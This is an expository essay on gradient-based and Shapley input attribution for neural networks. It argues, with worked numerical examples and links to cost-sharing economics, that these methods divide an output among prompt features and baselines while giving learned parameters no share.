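# Why gradient-based input attribution credits prompt tokens and never learned parameters

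## How input attribution divides an output among prompt tokens

Input attribution methods explain a single output of a trained machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, positive or negative, for its contribution to that output. The features are pixels in an image classifier and pieces of the prompt's text in a language model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the main families of methods and find that most methods aim for numbers that add up to the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on a reference input.

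Input attribution can be used for debugging. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a method called integrated gradients and tried it on a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. As hoped, the words "how many" received high scores when the model predicted a numeric answer, but the name "charles" turned up as a trigger for yes-or-no answers, an unwanted correlation that the model had learned.

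When a language model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it supplies a fact that the five words of the prompt do not contain. It can do this only because training changed its weights. Yet an input attribution method divides all its credit among the five words and gives none to the weights.

### From text to a score

Language models work on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The vocabulary is a fixed list that gives each possible token an index, and the embedding matrix is a table with one row of numbers for each index. That row is the token's embedding, and its numbers are the token's coordinates. In an example from *A Mathematical Explanation of Transformers* (2025), the sentence "Life is like a boat" becomes five tokens with 512 coordinates each, so the model receives a table of 5 × 512 =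 2,560 numbers. Real systems use longer rows. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) describes Llama 3 70b as a relatively small model, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 8,192 coordinates per token.

The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, which multiply them by matrices, add constants, apply simple nonlinear functions and mix information between positions. The model then turns the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calls these scores logits, the standard name, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities for the next token. An attribution explains one number at a time, so the analyst picks a token, such as "Paris", and treats its logit or the logarithm of its probability as the output to explain.

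The matrices and constants are the model's parameters. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) writes a GPT-type model as a function of a token sequence x given all its parameters θ, which comprise the embedding matrices, the attention weights, the weights and biases of every layer, and the final scoring matrix. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces the growth in the number of parameters from hundreds of millions in GPT-2 to nearly a trillion in recent models. Training sets the parameters, which then stay the same for every prompt. In the notation f(x; θ) for the output, the semicolon separates the prompt tokens from these fixed parameters.

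Inputs and parameters are not completely separate, because the embedding matrix is part of θ and the vector for "France" is therefore learned in training. Attribution methods still count this vector as input because a different prompt would select different rows of the matrix.

The gradient is a list of slopes. If raising one coordinate xᵢ of one embedding by 0.01 raises the score for "Paris" by 0.03, the slope along that coordinate, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is about 3. The output also has a slope along every parameter, and training uses those slopes to decide how to change θ. Input attribution holds θ fixed and uses only the slopes along x.

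### Why credit needs a baseline

The least computationally demanding way to turn slopes into credit is to multiply each coordinate by its slope. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attribution patterns, does this by default because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model. For a linear model without a constant term, the products add up exactly to the output. In deep networks, the method can fail where the output flattens out. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the product is zero and x gets no credit, even though it raised the output.

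"Raised" implies a comparison, and the complaint makes sense only if the alternative is x = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues note that when people blame a cause, "we implicitly consider the absence of the cause as a baseline". Saying that the word "France" contributed to "Paris" is likewise a claim about what the model would have output without "France". Since a model always needs some input, absence has to be represented by another input, the baseline x′.

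"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses an all-black image as the baseline for image models and all-zero embeddings as the baseline for text models. For a translation system, it zeroes the embeddings of every token except the start and end markers. The paper acknowledges that no real text has such embeddings, but argues that zero is a reasonable choice because training tends to give less important words shorter vectors, so a completely unimportant word would have a vector of length zero.

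Some researchers are less comfortable using zero vectors or padding tokens as the baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the embedding of the mask token instead. Its model is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position, so the mask token comes to represent missing information during training. Models that write from left to right have no trained equivalent, and by this argument they never learned to treat zero vectors or padding tokens as missing information.

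A badly chosen baseline can hide a cause completely. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient whose reading is 0. If the baseline is all zeros, the reading equals the value used to represent a missing reading, so it receives no credit for a prediction of high risk.

### Integrated gradients

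Integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line and adds up slopes along the way. Let α run from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the model receives x′, at α = 1 it receives x, and in between it receives the blend x′ + α(x − x′). The share of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′); θ)/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope along feature i over the line, and the factor in front is the total change in feature i. This fixes the flat example. As x goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the change in x, which is 2, gives x a credit of 1, the full change in the output.

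The credit matches the change because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. The output at point α of the line is g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′); θ), a function of one variable, so its total change equals the integral of its rate of change.

g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα

By the chain rule, the output's rate of change is a sum with one term per feature. Each term is the output's slope along that feature times the feature's speed. On a straight line from x′ to x, feature i moves at a constant speed of xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

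g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′); θ)/∂xᵢ

θ has no term of its own in this sum, since it does not move as α moves. Putting the sum under the integral and integrating term by term turns each term into IGᵢ. The left-hand side is the output on the input minus the output on the baseline, and so

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x; θ) − f(x′; θ)

This property is called completeness, and it holds for any baseline. For the proof, Sundararajan and colleagues require f to be continuous, with slopes that jump only on a set of measure zero. ReLU networks meet this condition.

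In practice, analysts approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5 percent of the integral, though their translation system needed 100 to 1,000 because it was highly nonlinear. By completeness, the shares should sum to f(x; θ) − f(x′; θ), so if their sum is far off, the analyst needs more points.

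So far, each share belongs to a single coordinate, which gives 2,560 shares for "Life is like a boat". The usual next step is to add up the 512 shares of each token, which leaves five scores. Completeness still holds, because regrouping the terms of a sum does not change its total. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this with a version of integrated gradients that works on the activations of a chosen layer. Its token scores add up to the output with the prompt minus the output with the prompt masked. A positive score means that the token pushes the model towards the target, and a negative score means that it pushes the model away.

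*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) takes the length of each token's vector of shares (the square root of the sum of squares) instead of summing the shares. These lengths are never negative, and they no longer add up to the difference in output. The same paper reports that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models. In its illustration, most of the influence went to the earliest tokens of the context, while "Columbia", the word that mattered for the meaning, received almost none. One illustration with 20 points on the line is weak evidence for such a general claim. The criticism also concerns only how credit is divided among prompt tokens, so a better method of dividing it would still credit only those tokens.

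### Shapley values

The Shapley value reaches the same total without gradients. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. For attribution the players are the input features, and one needs a function v(S) for what a group S of players achieves by itself. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, study several candidates. In the one they favour, the features in S take their actual values and all others take their baseline values:

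v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere; θ)

Now line up the players in some order and switch them from baseline to actual value one at a time. Each player's marginal contribution is the change in v at the moment it joins. Since that change can depend on who has joined already, the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. With n players there are n! orders, and the share of player i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [v(players before i, and i) − v(players before i)]

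We can prove completeness, which the Shapley literature calls efficiency, without calculus. If we number the players by their place in any one order, their contributions are v({1}) − v(∅), then v({1, 2}) − v({1}), and so on up to v(all) − v(all but the last). In the sum, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is v(all) − v(∅). Every order gives this total, so the average does too. With v as above, v(all) is f(x; θ) and v(∅) is f(x′; θ), so the shares sum to the same difference as before.

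An analyst can treat each token, rather than each coordinate, as one player and swap its entire embedding at once, which yields token scores directly. An exact calculation requires the value of v for each of the 2ⁿ groups, and Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. For longer prompts, analysts sample random orders and accept some error.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe the relation between Shapley values and integrated gradients geometrically. With two features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. Shapley values average over the two routes along the edges, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal. If we divide each feature into many small steps and treat every step as a separate player, most routes stay close to the diagonal, and for a smooth f the Shapley shares converge to those of integrated gradients.

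### Two small functions

Let f(x₁, x₂) = 2·x₁ + x₁·x₂, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). The output is 2 + 3 = 5 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so the difference to divide between x₁ and x₂ is 5.

Integrated gradients averages each slope along the line from baseline to input, which consists of the points (α, 3α) for α from 0 to 1. The slope along x₁ is 2 + x₂, which equals 2 + 3α on the line and averages 3.5. Since x₁ changes by 1, its share is 1 × 3.5 = 3.5. The slope along x₂ is x₁, which equals α on the line and averages 0.5. Since x₂ changes by 3, its share is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

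The Shapley value averages over only two orders here, x₁ first or x₂ first. Adding x₁ first brings the output to f(1, 0) = 2, while adding x₂ first leaves it at f(0, 3) = 0.

| Order of joining | x₁ adds | x₂ adds |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 2 | 3 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Both methods give 3.5 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂, which sum to 5. The term 2·x₁ goes wholly to x₁. The product x₁·x₂ contributes 3, which neither feature can produce alone, and the methods split it evenly. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the two methods agree on every function that is a sum of one-feature terms and plain products of features.

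The baseline matters more here than the method. If the baseline moves to (1, 0) while the function and input stay the same, x₁ equals its baseline value and gets 0, while x₂ gets 3. The remaining 2, previously credited to x₁, is now part of the baseline output f(1, 0), which is not credited to any feature.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give different results on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is the smaller number, so the output equals x₁ and has zero slope along x₂. Integrated gradients therefore gives (1, 0). The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can change from their baseline values to their input values. In either order, the first change adds nothing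 because the other feature is still at 0, and the second adds the whole 1, so the average is (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other, which seems reasonable because x₁ limits the output, but raising x₁ without x₂ would leave the output at 0.

Functions of this kind are not unusual, since networks with ReLUs naturally produce maxima and minima. Feng and colleagues found a modest gap between the methods in simulations on tabular data with at most eight features, but this is weak evidence about a language model with thousands of tokens in its prompt. Whatever the size of the gap in a language model, both methods divide the same total.

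### Where the parameters are

The coefficients in the first function have gone without names so far. Call them w and u, so that f = w·x₁ + u·x₁·x₂ with w = 2 and u = 1. If this were a trained model, w and u would be its parameters. With the baseline at (0, 0), the two shares are

x₁ receives w·x₁ + u·x₁·x₂/2

x₂ receives u·x₁·x₂/2

If training had ended at w = 4 instead, the output on the same input would be 7, and the shares would be 5.5 and 1.5. Only a parameter differs, yet the attribution credits the additional 2 to x₁.

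In a language model, the learned parameters θ enter every slope that integrated gradients averages and every v(S) used to compute a Shapley value, and they appear in both terms of f(x; θ) − f(x′; θ). But θ receives no share of the output because the index i runs only over the features of the prompt. For "The capital of France is", the shares go to the five words.

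## Why the axioms leave parameters without a share

Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at integrated gradients by choosing axioms, properties that they thought every attribution method should have. This can give the impression that the axioms prove that parameters deserve no credit. The reasoning behind the missing share goes as follows:

- The model is a function of its input, with the parameters already filled in.
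- Only the arguments of that function can receive a share.
- By completeness, the shares add up to the whole difference between the output and the baseline output.
- Therefore, no part of the difference remains for the parameters.

Parameters receive no share because the method treats the model as a function of its input alone and gives shares only to the function's arguments. No axiom implies either assumption. Sundararajan and colleagues build both into their definition of the problem, before they state any axiom. They represent the network as a function F of n numbers and define an attribution as a list of n numbers in which entry i is the contribution of xᵢ. This list has no entry for a weight. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) use a similar definition in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. They acknowledge in a footnote that one could widen it to include the model's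 implementation, but keep the narrower version for their paper.

This argument depends only partly on completeness. One commenter on Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post in which the AI safety organisation defends integrated gradients, would give up completeness because no sensible method seems to achieve it. The parameters would still get no share, because the list of attributions would have no entry for them. Completeness only rules out a remainder that an analyst could assign to the parameters afterwards.

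### What each axiom varies

An axiom could still justify giving parameters no share if it implied that their contribution is zero. The table gives four axioms in the form used in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023).

| Axiom | What varies | What stays fixed | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | One feature | The function | A feature that never changes the output receives 0 |
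| Linearity | The function, from F and G to aF + bG | Input and baseline | The shares are a times those for F plus b times those for G |
| Symmetry | Two features, which swap values | The function | If swapping never changes the output, two features with equal values and equal baseline values receive equal shares |
| Implementation invariance | The network, including its weights | The function it computes, the input and the baseline | The shares stay the same |

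In the earlier function f = w·x₁ + u·x₁·x₂, the output rose by 2 when w rose from 2 to 4, so w affects the output. It has no share because it is not a feature. This differs from the share of zero that the dummy axiom assigns to a feature that makes no difference to the output.

Linearity is more revealing because it applies across models with different weights. The change in w adds the function 2·x₁ to f, so by linearity the new shares are the old ones plus the shares for 2·x₁. Since x₂ does not affect 2·x₁, the dummy axiom gives x₂ a share of 0 in that function, and completeness then gives x₁ the full 2. Every method that satisfies these three axioms must therefore credit x₁ with the effect of a change in w, however it divides the rest.

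In the product w·x₁, x₁ receives the whole product as its share because w is a constant here, even though swapping the two factors changes nothing. If both were arguments and both went from 0 to the same value, symmetry would require equal shares. Applying the same axioms to a function of x and θ together would give parameters shares, and some methods do include parameters among the players that share credit.

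### Two networks, one function

Implementation invariance is the only one of these axioms that directly concerns the weights. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an architecture may have more freedom than it needs to represent a function. Two sets of parameter values can then give the same function, and training may end at either, depending on where it started. They consider it undesirable for attributions to differ between the two sets.

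The axiom excludes some methods, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through the network using ratios of finite changes instead of slopes. The chain rule does not generally hold for these ratios, so the result can depend on how the network divides its calculation into steps. But the axiom adds nothing for a method defined on functions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, call it "pointless" if it refers to functions rather than algorithms. They are right, because a method that receives only F has no access to the weights.

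Suppose we still wanted to extend the axiom to credit for individual weights. A network with one input and two weights might compute w₂·ReLU(w₁·x). Replacing w₁ with c·w₁ and w₂ with w₂/c, for any positive c, leaves this function unchanged, because multiplying ReLU's input by c also multiplies its output by c, which dividing w₂ by c cancels. With c = 4, the weights (1, 2) become (4, ½). Both networks output 6 at x = 3, and integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x a credit of 6 in both.

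Credit for the weights, by contrast, can differ between two networks that agree on every input. Suppose the initial weights were (1, 1), which gave an output of 3 at x = 3, and we divide the gain of 3 by the Shapley method with the weights as players. If training ended at (1, 2), only w₂ changed, so w₂ receives 3 and w₁ receives 0. If training ended at (4, ½), changing w₁ first adds 9 and then changing w₂ subtracts 6. In the opposite order, changing w₂ subtracts 1.5 and changing w₁ adds 4.5. The averages are 6.75 for w₁ and −3.75 for w₂, so w₂ receives all the credit in the first network and negative credit in the second.

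Some scores for weights pass this test, such as each weight multiplied by the output's derivative with respect to it, which gives 6 for both weights in both networks. But a network with a single weight, v·ReLU(x) with v = 2, computes the same function. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions, which is impossible when one network has one weight and another has two. Input attributions avoid this problem because networks that compute the same function have the same inputs. For weights, we would first have to decide which weight in one network corresponds to which weight in another, and there may be no sensible way to do that.

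The weights do contribute to the output, since setting either one to zero takes it from 6 to 0 in both two-weight networks. Their combined credit is also the same in both networks, since 0 + 3 and 6.75 − 3.75 both equal the gain of 3. But the credit is divided differently between the weights, so an individual weight's score depends on the particular network and not just on the function it computes.

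### What the uniqueness theorems establish

Path methods add up slopes along a route from baseline to input, and the route need not be straight. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averaging over several paths allows other solutions, including the Shapley value.

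The claim about path methods relies on Friedman (2004), *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, which represents a class of cost-sharing methods as sums of path methods. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this result does not carry over to neural networks. Friedman's theorem considers only methods whose shares are never negative, and it assumes that the cost function is smooth, equals zero at zero demand, and never falls as demand rises. Neural networks need not satisfy any of these conditions, and their attributions can be negative.

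For example, suppose F = x₁·x₂, the baseline is (0, 0), the input is (1, 1), and the path overshoots the input. The path first raises x₁ to 2 while x₂ is 0, which adds nothing to F. It then raises x₂ to 1, which adds 2, and finally lowers x₁ to 1, which subtracts 1. The shares are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They sum to 1, as completeness requires, but x₁ gets a negative share even though raising it never lowers F. An average of paths that only move towards the input could not give x₁ a negative share here.

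Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It forbids negative shares whenever moving features from their baseline values towards their actual values never lowers the output. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never turn back. Requiring a single path that preserves symmetry is still not enough to single out integrated gradients, because Lerma and Lucas found other such paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that preserves symmetry if the shares must also be unaffected by changes to a feature's units or zero point.

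These corrections matter for choosing between methods, but parameters are still excluded, because both the original theorem and its corrected versions consider only methods that take an input, a baseline and a function, and return one number per input feature. Even if integrated gradients is unique within that class, there may be other reasonable ways to give credit for an output.

The same axioms can also be applied to different players. Apollo Research uses integrated gradients between hidden layers, where the players are a layer's activations (the numbers it passes on) and the output to explain is a later activation. If an analyst folds the biases into the activations, a bias can also receive credit, and Apollo Research asks whether its baseline should then be zero. The axioms do not determine the answer, because they apply only after someone has chosen the players and the baseline.

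### The technology in cost sharing

The decision to leave parameters out makes more sense in economics, where people first used these axioms to divide bills. In *Allocation of Shared Costs*, Billera and Heath (1982) drew on Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's work on games with a continuum of players to show that exactly one procedure for allocating the costs of a common process has four desirable properties. In *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, Samet and Tauman (1982) report that Billera, Heath and Raanan first proposed the procedure for telephone charges, and that Cornell University adopted it for its internal telephone billing.

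Samet and Tauman consider a producer with a given technology who pays fixed prices for materials and labour. From these they derive a cost function F(x), the lowest cost of producing the quantities x₁, x₂ and so on. If the producer makes the quantities a, the Aumann-Shapley price of good i is its average marginal cost as production grows in proportion from 0 to a:

pᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(t·a)/∂xᵢ dt

Multiplying the price by the quantity aᵢ gives the total charge for good i, which equals its integrated gradient with a baseline of zero. The goods correspond to prompt features, the cost to the output, and the technology to θ. A different telephone exchange would change every price, just as different weights would change every slope, but the bill has no entry for the exchange. This is sensible for a bill because customers can pay for their calls and an exchange cannot. That reason for leaving out the technology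 does not apply to machine learning, where the method assigns credit for a model's output and nobody has to pay.

Samet and Tauman also assume F(0) = 0, so producing nothing costs nothing. A trained model usually gives some non-zero output f(x′) on its baseline x′. Attribution methods satisfy the assumption by subtracting this output. Janzing and colleagues, for example, subtract it from the value of every group of features, which gives the empty group a value of 0. Analysts can set the baseline output aside because, unlike a firm's fixed costs, it doesn't have to be recovered from anyone.

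### How economists divided fixed costs

*An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices* (Mirman, Samet and Tauman, 1983) showed that the axioms contradict each other once there is a fixed cost. Suppose a firm produces one unit each of two goods, and its total cost is x₁ + x₂ + C, where C is the fixed cost. The consistency axiom requires goods with the same effect on cost to have the same price, so these two prices must be equal. Additivity, the counterpart of linearity, lets us divide the cost into parts, price each part separately and add the results. But if the parts are x₁ and x₂ + C, the price of the first good is 1 and the price of the second is 1 + C.

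Mirman and colleagues keep consistency and weaken additivity. They consider simpler rules but find that these violate other axioms. An equal charge per unit depends on whether one measures a good in kilograms or tons. An equal charge per good can produce different prices for red and blue cars that cost the same to make. Under their weaker axiom, some way of splitting the fixed cost between the parts must exist, and a part with a larger variable cost must carry at least as much of it. Together with the other axioms, this leaves one rule, which multiplies every price by the same factor:

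1 + C/F(a)

Here F(a) is the variable cost. If the shares of a variable cost of 5 are 3.5 and 1.5, adding a fixed cost of 10 raises the total to 15 and triples the shares to 10.5 and 4.5.

They also describe an indirect solution for firms that can choose their technology. In their example, one technology costs 3x₁ + 2x₂ and another costs x₁ + x₂ + 9. The firm makes six units of each good, so it uses the second technology, which is cheaper at 21. The calculation follows production from (0, 0) to (6, 6), using the cheaper technology at each point. It switches halfway, so the marginal costs are 3 and 2 in the first half and 1 and 1 in the second. The average prices are therefore 2 and 1.50, and the goods are charged 12 and 9. The second technology's marginal costs account for 6 of each charge, and the remaining 6 and 3 cover the fixed cost of 9. Applying the proportional rule directly to the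 second technology would charge each good 10.50, splitting the fixed cost equally.

The two approaches can disagree about how much of the cost to assign to each good, but both assign the entire fixed cost to the goods. The technology receives no share, even in the calculation where it changes along the way. Applied to a language model, the proportional rule would likewise assign the baseline output to the prompt tokens, so the parameters would still receive no share. The rule would also fit poorly because it assumes that neither the fixed nor the variable cost is negative, whereas log-probabilities are never positive and a prompt can lower the output. The factor's denominator is the difference between the output and the baseline output, so the factor becomes enormous when the two are close.

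### Affecting the scores without receiving one

A parameter can completely determine an attribution and still receive no credit. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient with respect to the inputs is (w₁, w₂). The weight w₁ is therefore the score for x₁, and w₂ is the score for x₂.

In larger networks, it is less obvious whether attributions depend on what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by replacing trained weights with random ones and comparing the saliency maps (images of the attribution scores) before and after. They randomised the layers either cumulatively, from the output layer down, or one at a time with the others left intact. If a map stays the same when the weights are random, it cannot help anyone debug what the model has learned.

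When parts of the network were randomized, the plain gradient maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backward through the network, produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. With the signs kept, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both results can be explained with a linear model and a baseline of zero, where the share of pixel i is wᵢ·xᵢ. Random weights scramble the signs, but the picture survives because the input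 is a factor in each score, so black pixels still receive 0 and bright ones still tend to receive large scores.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) question what the test can establish. They cite work in which integrated gradients passes the cumulative test when the signs of its attributions are kept. They also prove that maps of pure noise score very well on a standard measure of change, because noise from one model does not resemble noise from another. A method can therefore improve its result by producing noisier maps.

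Binder and colleagues also found that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the intact lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, randomising the layers above cannot make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give the patch a low score both before and after randomisation. Layers with skip connections, which copy activations past the weights, preserve even more. In a network with these connections, the class scores before and after randomising a layer remained clearly correlated. When the researchers covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient and integrated gradients, although it had ranked below them under randomisation.

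The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. These objections make the test unreliable for ranking methods, but Binder and colleagues do not dispute that good attributions should be sensitive to parameters. Researchers still use the test as a basic check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, uses it to show that a new image classifier's maps change when its weights are randomized.

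Randomising the weights of one layer at a time gives each layer a score for how similar the attribution map remains. This score reflects the layer's effect on the explanation and should not be treated as the layer's credit, and the scores for different layers do not add up to the output or to any difference in output. Under guided backpropagation, randomising a layer that is essential to the prediction can leave the map almost unchanged. The scores within the map belong to pixels, or to prompt tokens in a language model.

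## What part of training the baseline output holds

No prompt token receives credit for the baseline output, and the trained model produces it without seeing the actual prompt. It may therefore seem that the missing credit for training is there: the baseline output silently absorbs everything the model learned, and the tokens divide only what the prompt adds. To test this claim, we can move the baseline output to the other side of the completeness equation:

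f(x; θ) = f(x′; θ) + sum of the attributions

The baseline output and the attributions both depend on the parameters θ, so each reflects part of what the model learned in training. The baseline output is what the trained model produces on the baseline input, and the attributions reflect how that output changes as the input moves away from the baseline.

Linear regression shows the same split. *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog by the developers of integrated gradients, starts from the common practice of multiplying each feature's coefficient by its value. These products sum to the prediction minus the intercept. A regression learns its intercept and coefficients together from the same data, but only the intercept is left out of the features' shares. The intercept is therefore only part of what the regression learned.

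### Three ways to output 6

In each of the following cases the input is x = 3 and the output is 6.

| Model | Baseline | Baseline output | Credit to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 2x | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| f = 2x | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| f = 6 for every x | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose the initial model output 0 for every input, so the whole 6 is due to training in all three cases. In the first case, the model learned to double its input, and the baseline output contains none of training's contribution. The second case has the same parameters, but moving the baseline to 1 shifts 2 from x's credit to the baseline output. The baseline output contains all of training's contribution only in the third case, where the model learned to ignore its input.

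A model that isn't constant can also produce the numbers in the last row. With a baseline of 3, f = 2x has a baseline output of 6 and gives x no credit. With a baseline of −1, its baseline output is −2 and x gets a credit of 8, which is more than the whole output. Since the baseline output of f = 2x can be set to any value by moving the baseline, its size doesn't measure how much the model learned. A real network also usually gives a non-zero output on the baseline before training, so part of its baseline output may not come from training.

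The baseline output holds only what training makes the model output when the baseline replaces the actual input. If a language model tends to favour "Paris" even after a blank prompt, that tendency is in the baseline output. The methods credit the inputs with the model's learned responses to them, so the association between "France" and "Paris" is in the attributions of the five words in "The capital of France is".

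A different baseline would move this boundary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score for "Paris" is 1 on a blank prompt, 6 on "The capital of Italy is" and 15 on "The capital of France is". With the blank prompt as the baseline, the attributions of the five words sum to 14. With the Italian sentence as the baseline, the attribution is 9 for "France" and 0 for the other four words, which are the same in both sentences. The 5 points between the blank prompt and the Italian sentence presumably reflect what the model learned about sentences that should end with the name of a city. Changing the baseline moves these points from the attributions to the baseline output, although the model is unchanged. Sarpong and Commey call such baselines structured references, and give a paraphrase of a sentence as one example.

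Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example in which an input's credit includes a learned response. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts placed in two investments. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, are what the paper calls a local attribution, and they show where an extra dollar would earn more. A global attribution explains how the investments contributed to the final capital. If the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, a baseline of zero gives them shares of $105,000 and $10,000 (the paper misprints the latter figure as $1,000). The baseline output is 0, so the tenfold return the model learned for the second investment appears only in the credit for x₂.

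### Why developers want a baseline output near zero

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline has a score near zero. The attributions then sum to almost f(x; θ), so an analyst can ignore the baseline and read the attributions as dividing the whole output among the input features. A near-zero baseline term leaves all the learned responses in the attributions, so the baseline output does not contain everything the model has learned.

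In the main example in the Unofficial Google Data Science post, an image classifier labels a photograph "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961. The baseline, a black image, scores near zero, so the pixel attributions must add up to nearly all of that probability. The network needed labelled training images to learn what a fireboat looks like, but the attributions credit the pixels for what it learned.

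The post describes attributions with a neutral baseline as "a property of the input alone", which is too strong even setting the parameters aside. When the baseline's score is near zero, the attributions sum to roughly the input's score, but the baseline can still affect how that total is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an image of random noise to be as free of objects as a black one, yet black pixels can receive credit only with the noise baseline.

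Some networks have a baseline output of exactly zero however much they have learned. Ancona and colleagues consider networks whose biases are all zero and whose nonlinear functions turn 0 into 0, as ReLU does. If the input is all zeros, the first layer multiplies zeros by its weights and passes on zeros, and every later layer does the same. Training can change the weights in any way without moving this output, so everything that such a network learns affects the attributions alone. Ancona and colleagues report that the output on a zero input is often near zero even in networks with biases, and they call the choice of a zero baseline "reasonable, although arbitrary". (Some other methods give biases credit of their own.)

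Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline both to have a score near zero and to convey "a complete absence of signal". They point out that someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline for a picture of an elephant, the attributions could include artefacts of the altered picture.

The advice to choose a baseline with a score near zero suits probabilities, and Sundararajan and colleagues define the network's output as a number between 0 and 1. It does not suit log-probabilities or logits, which analysts often explain in language models. A log-probability of zero means a probability of 1, so the recommended baseline would be a prompt after which the model already assigns "Paris" a probability of 1. For logits, zero has no particular meaning. Adding 10 to the logit of every token raises both the output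 and the baseline output by 10 but leaves every probability and attribution unchanged, so two language models can make identical predictions and have very different baseline outputs.

### Average inputs and average outputs

When there is no obvious equivalent of a black image, the average input can serve as the baseline. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of Earth-system models, uses the climatological mean of each variable. A positive attribution then means that a feature raises the prediction above the model's output for the average climate. This output, which is usually not zero, reflects what the model learned to predict for average conditions, and the attributions reflect what it learned about departures from them.

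*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) presents an explicit baseline as an advantage because it "states the question being asked", but warns that a mean state may never occur in reality. The paper tests attribution methods on Lorenz-63, a three-variable system whose state circles around two lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, integrated gradients gives all three variables little importance near the centre of the system. The formula makes this likely even if the model responds strongly to its inputs there, because the variables are close to their baseline values. What the model learned about states near the mean is mostly in the baseline output.

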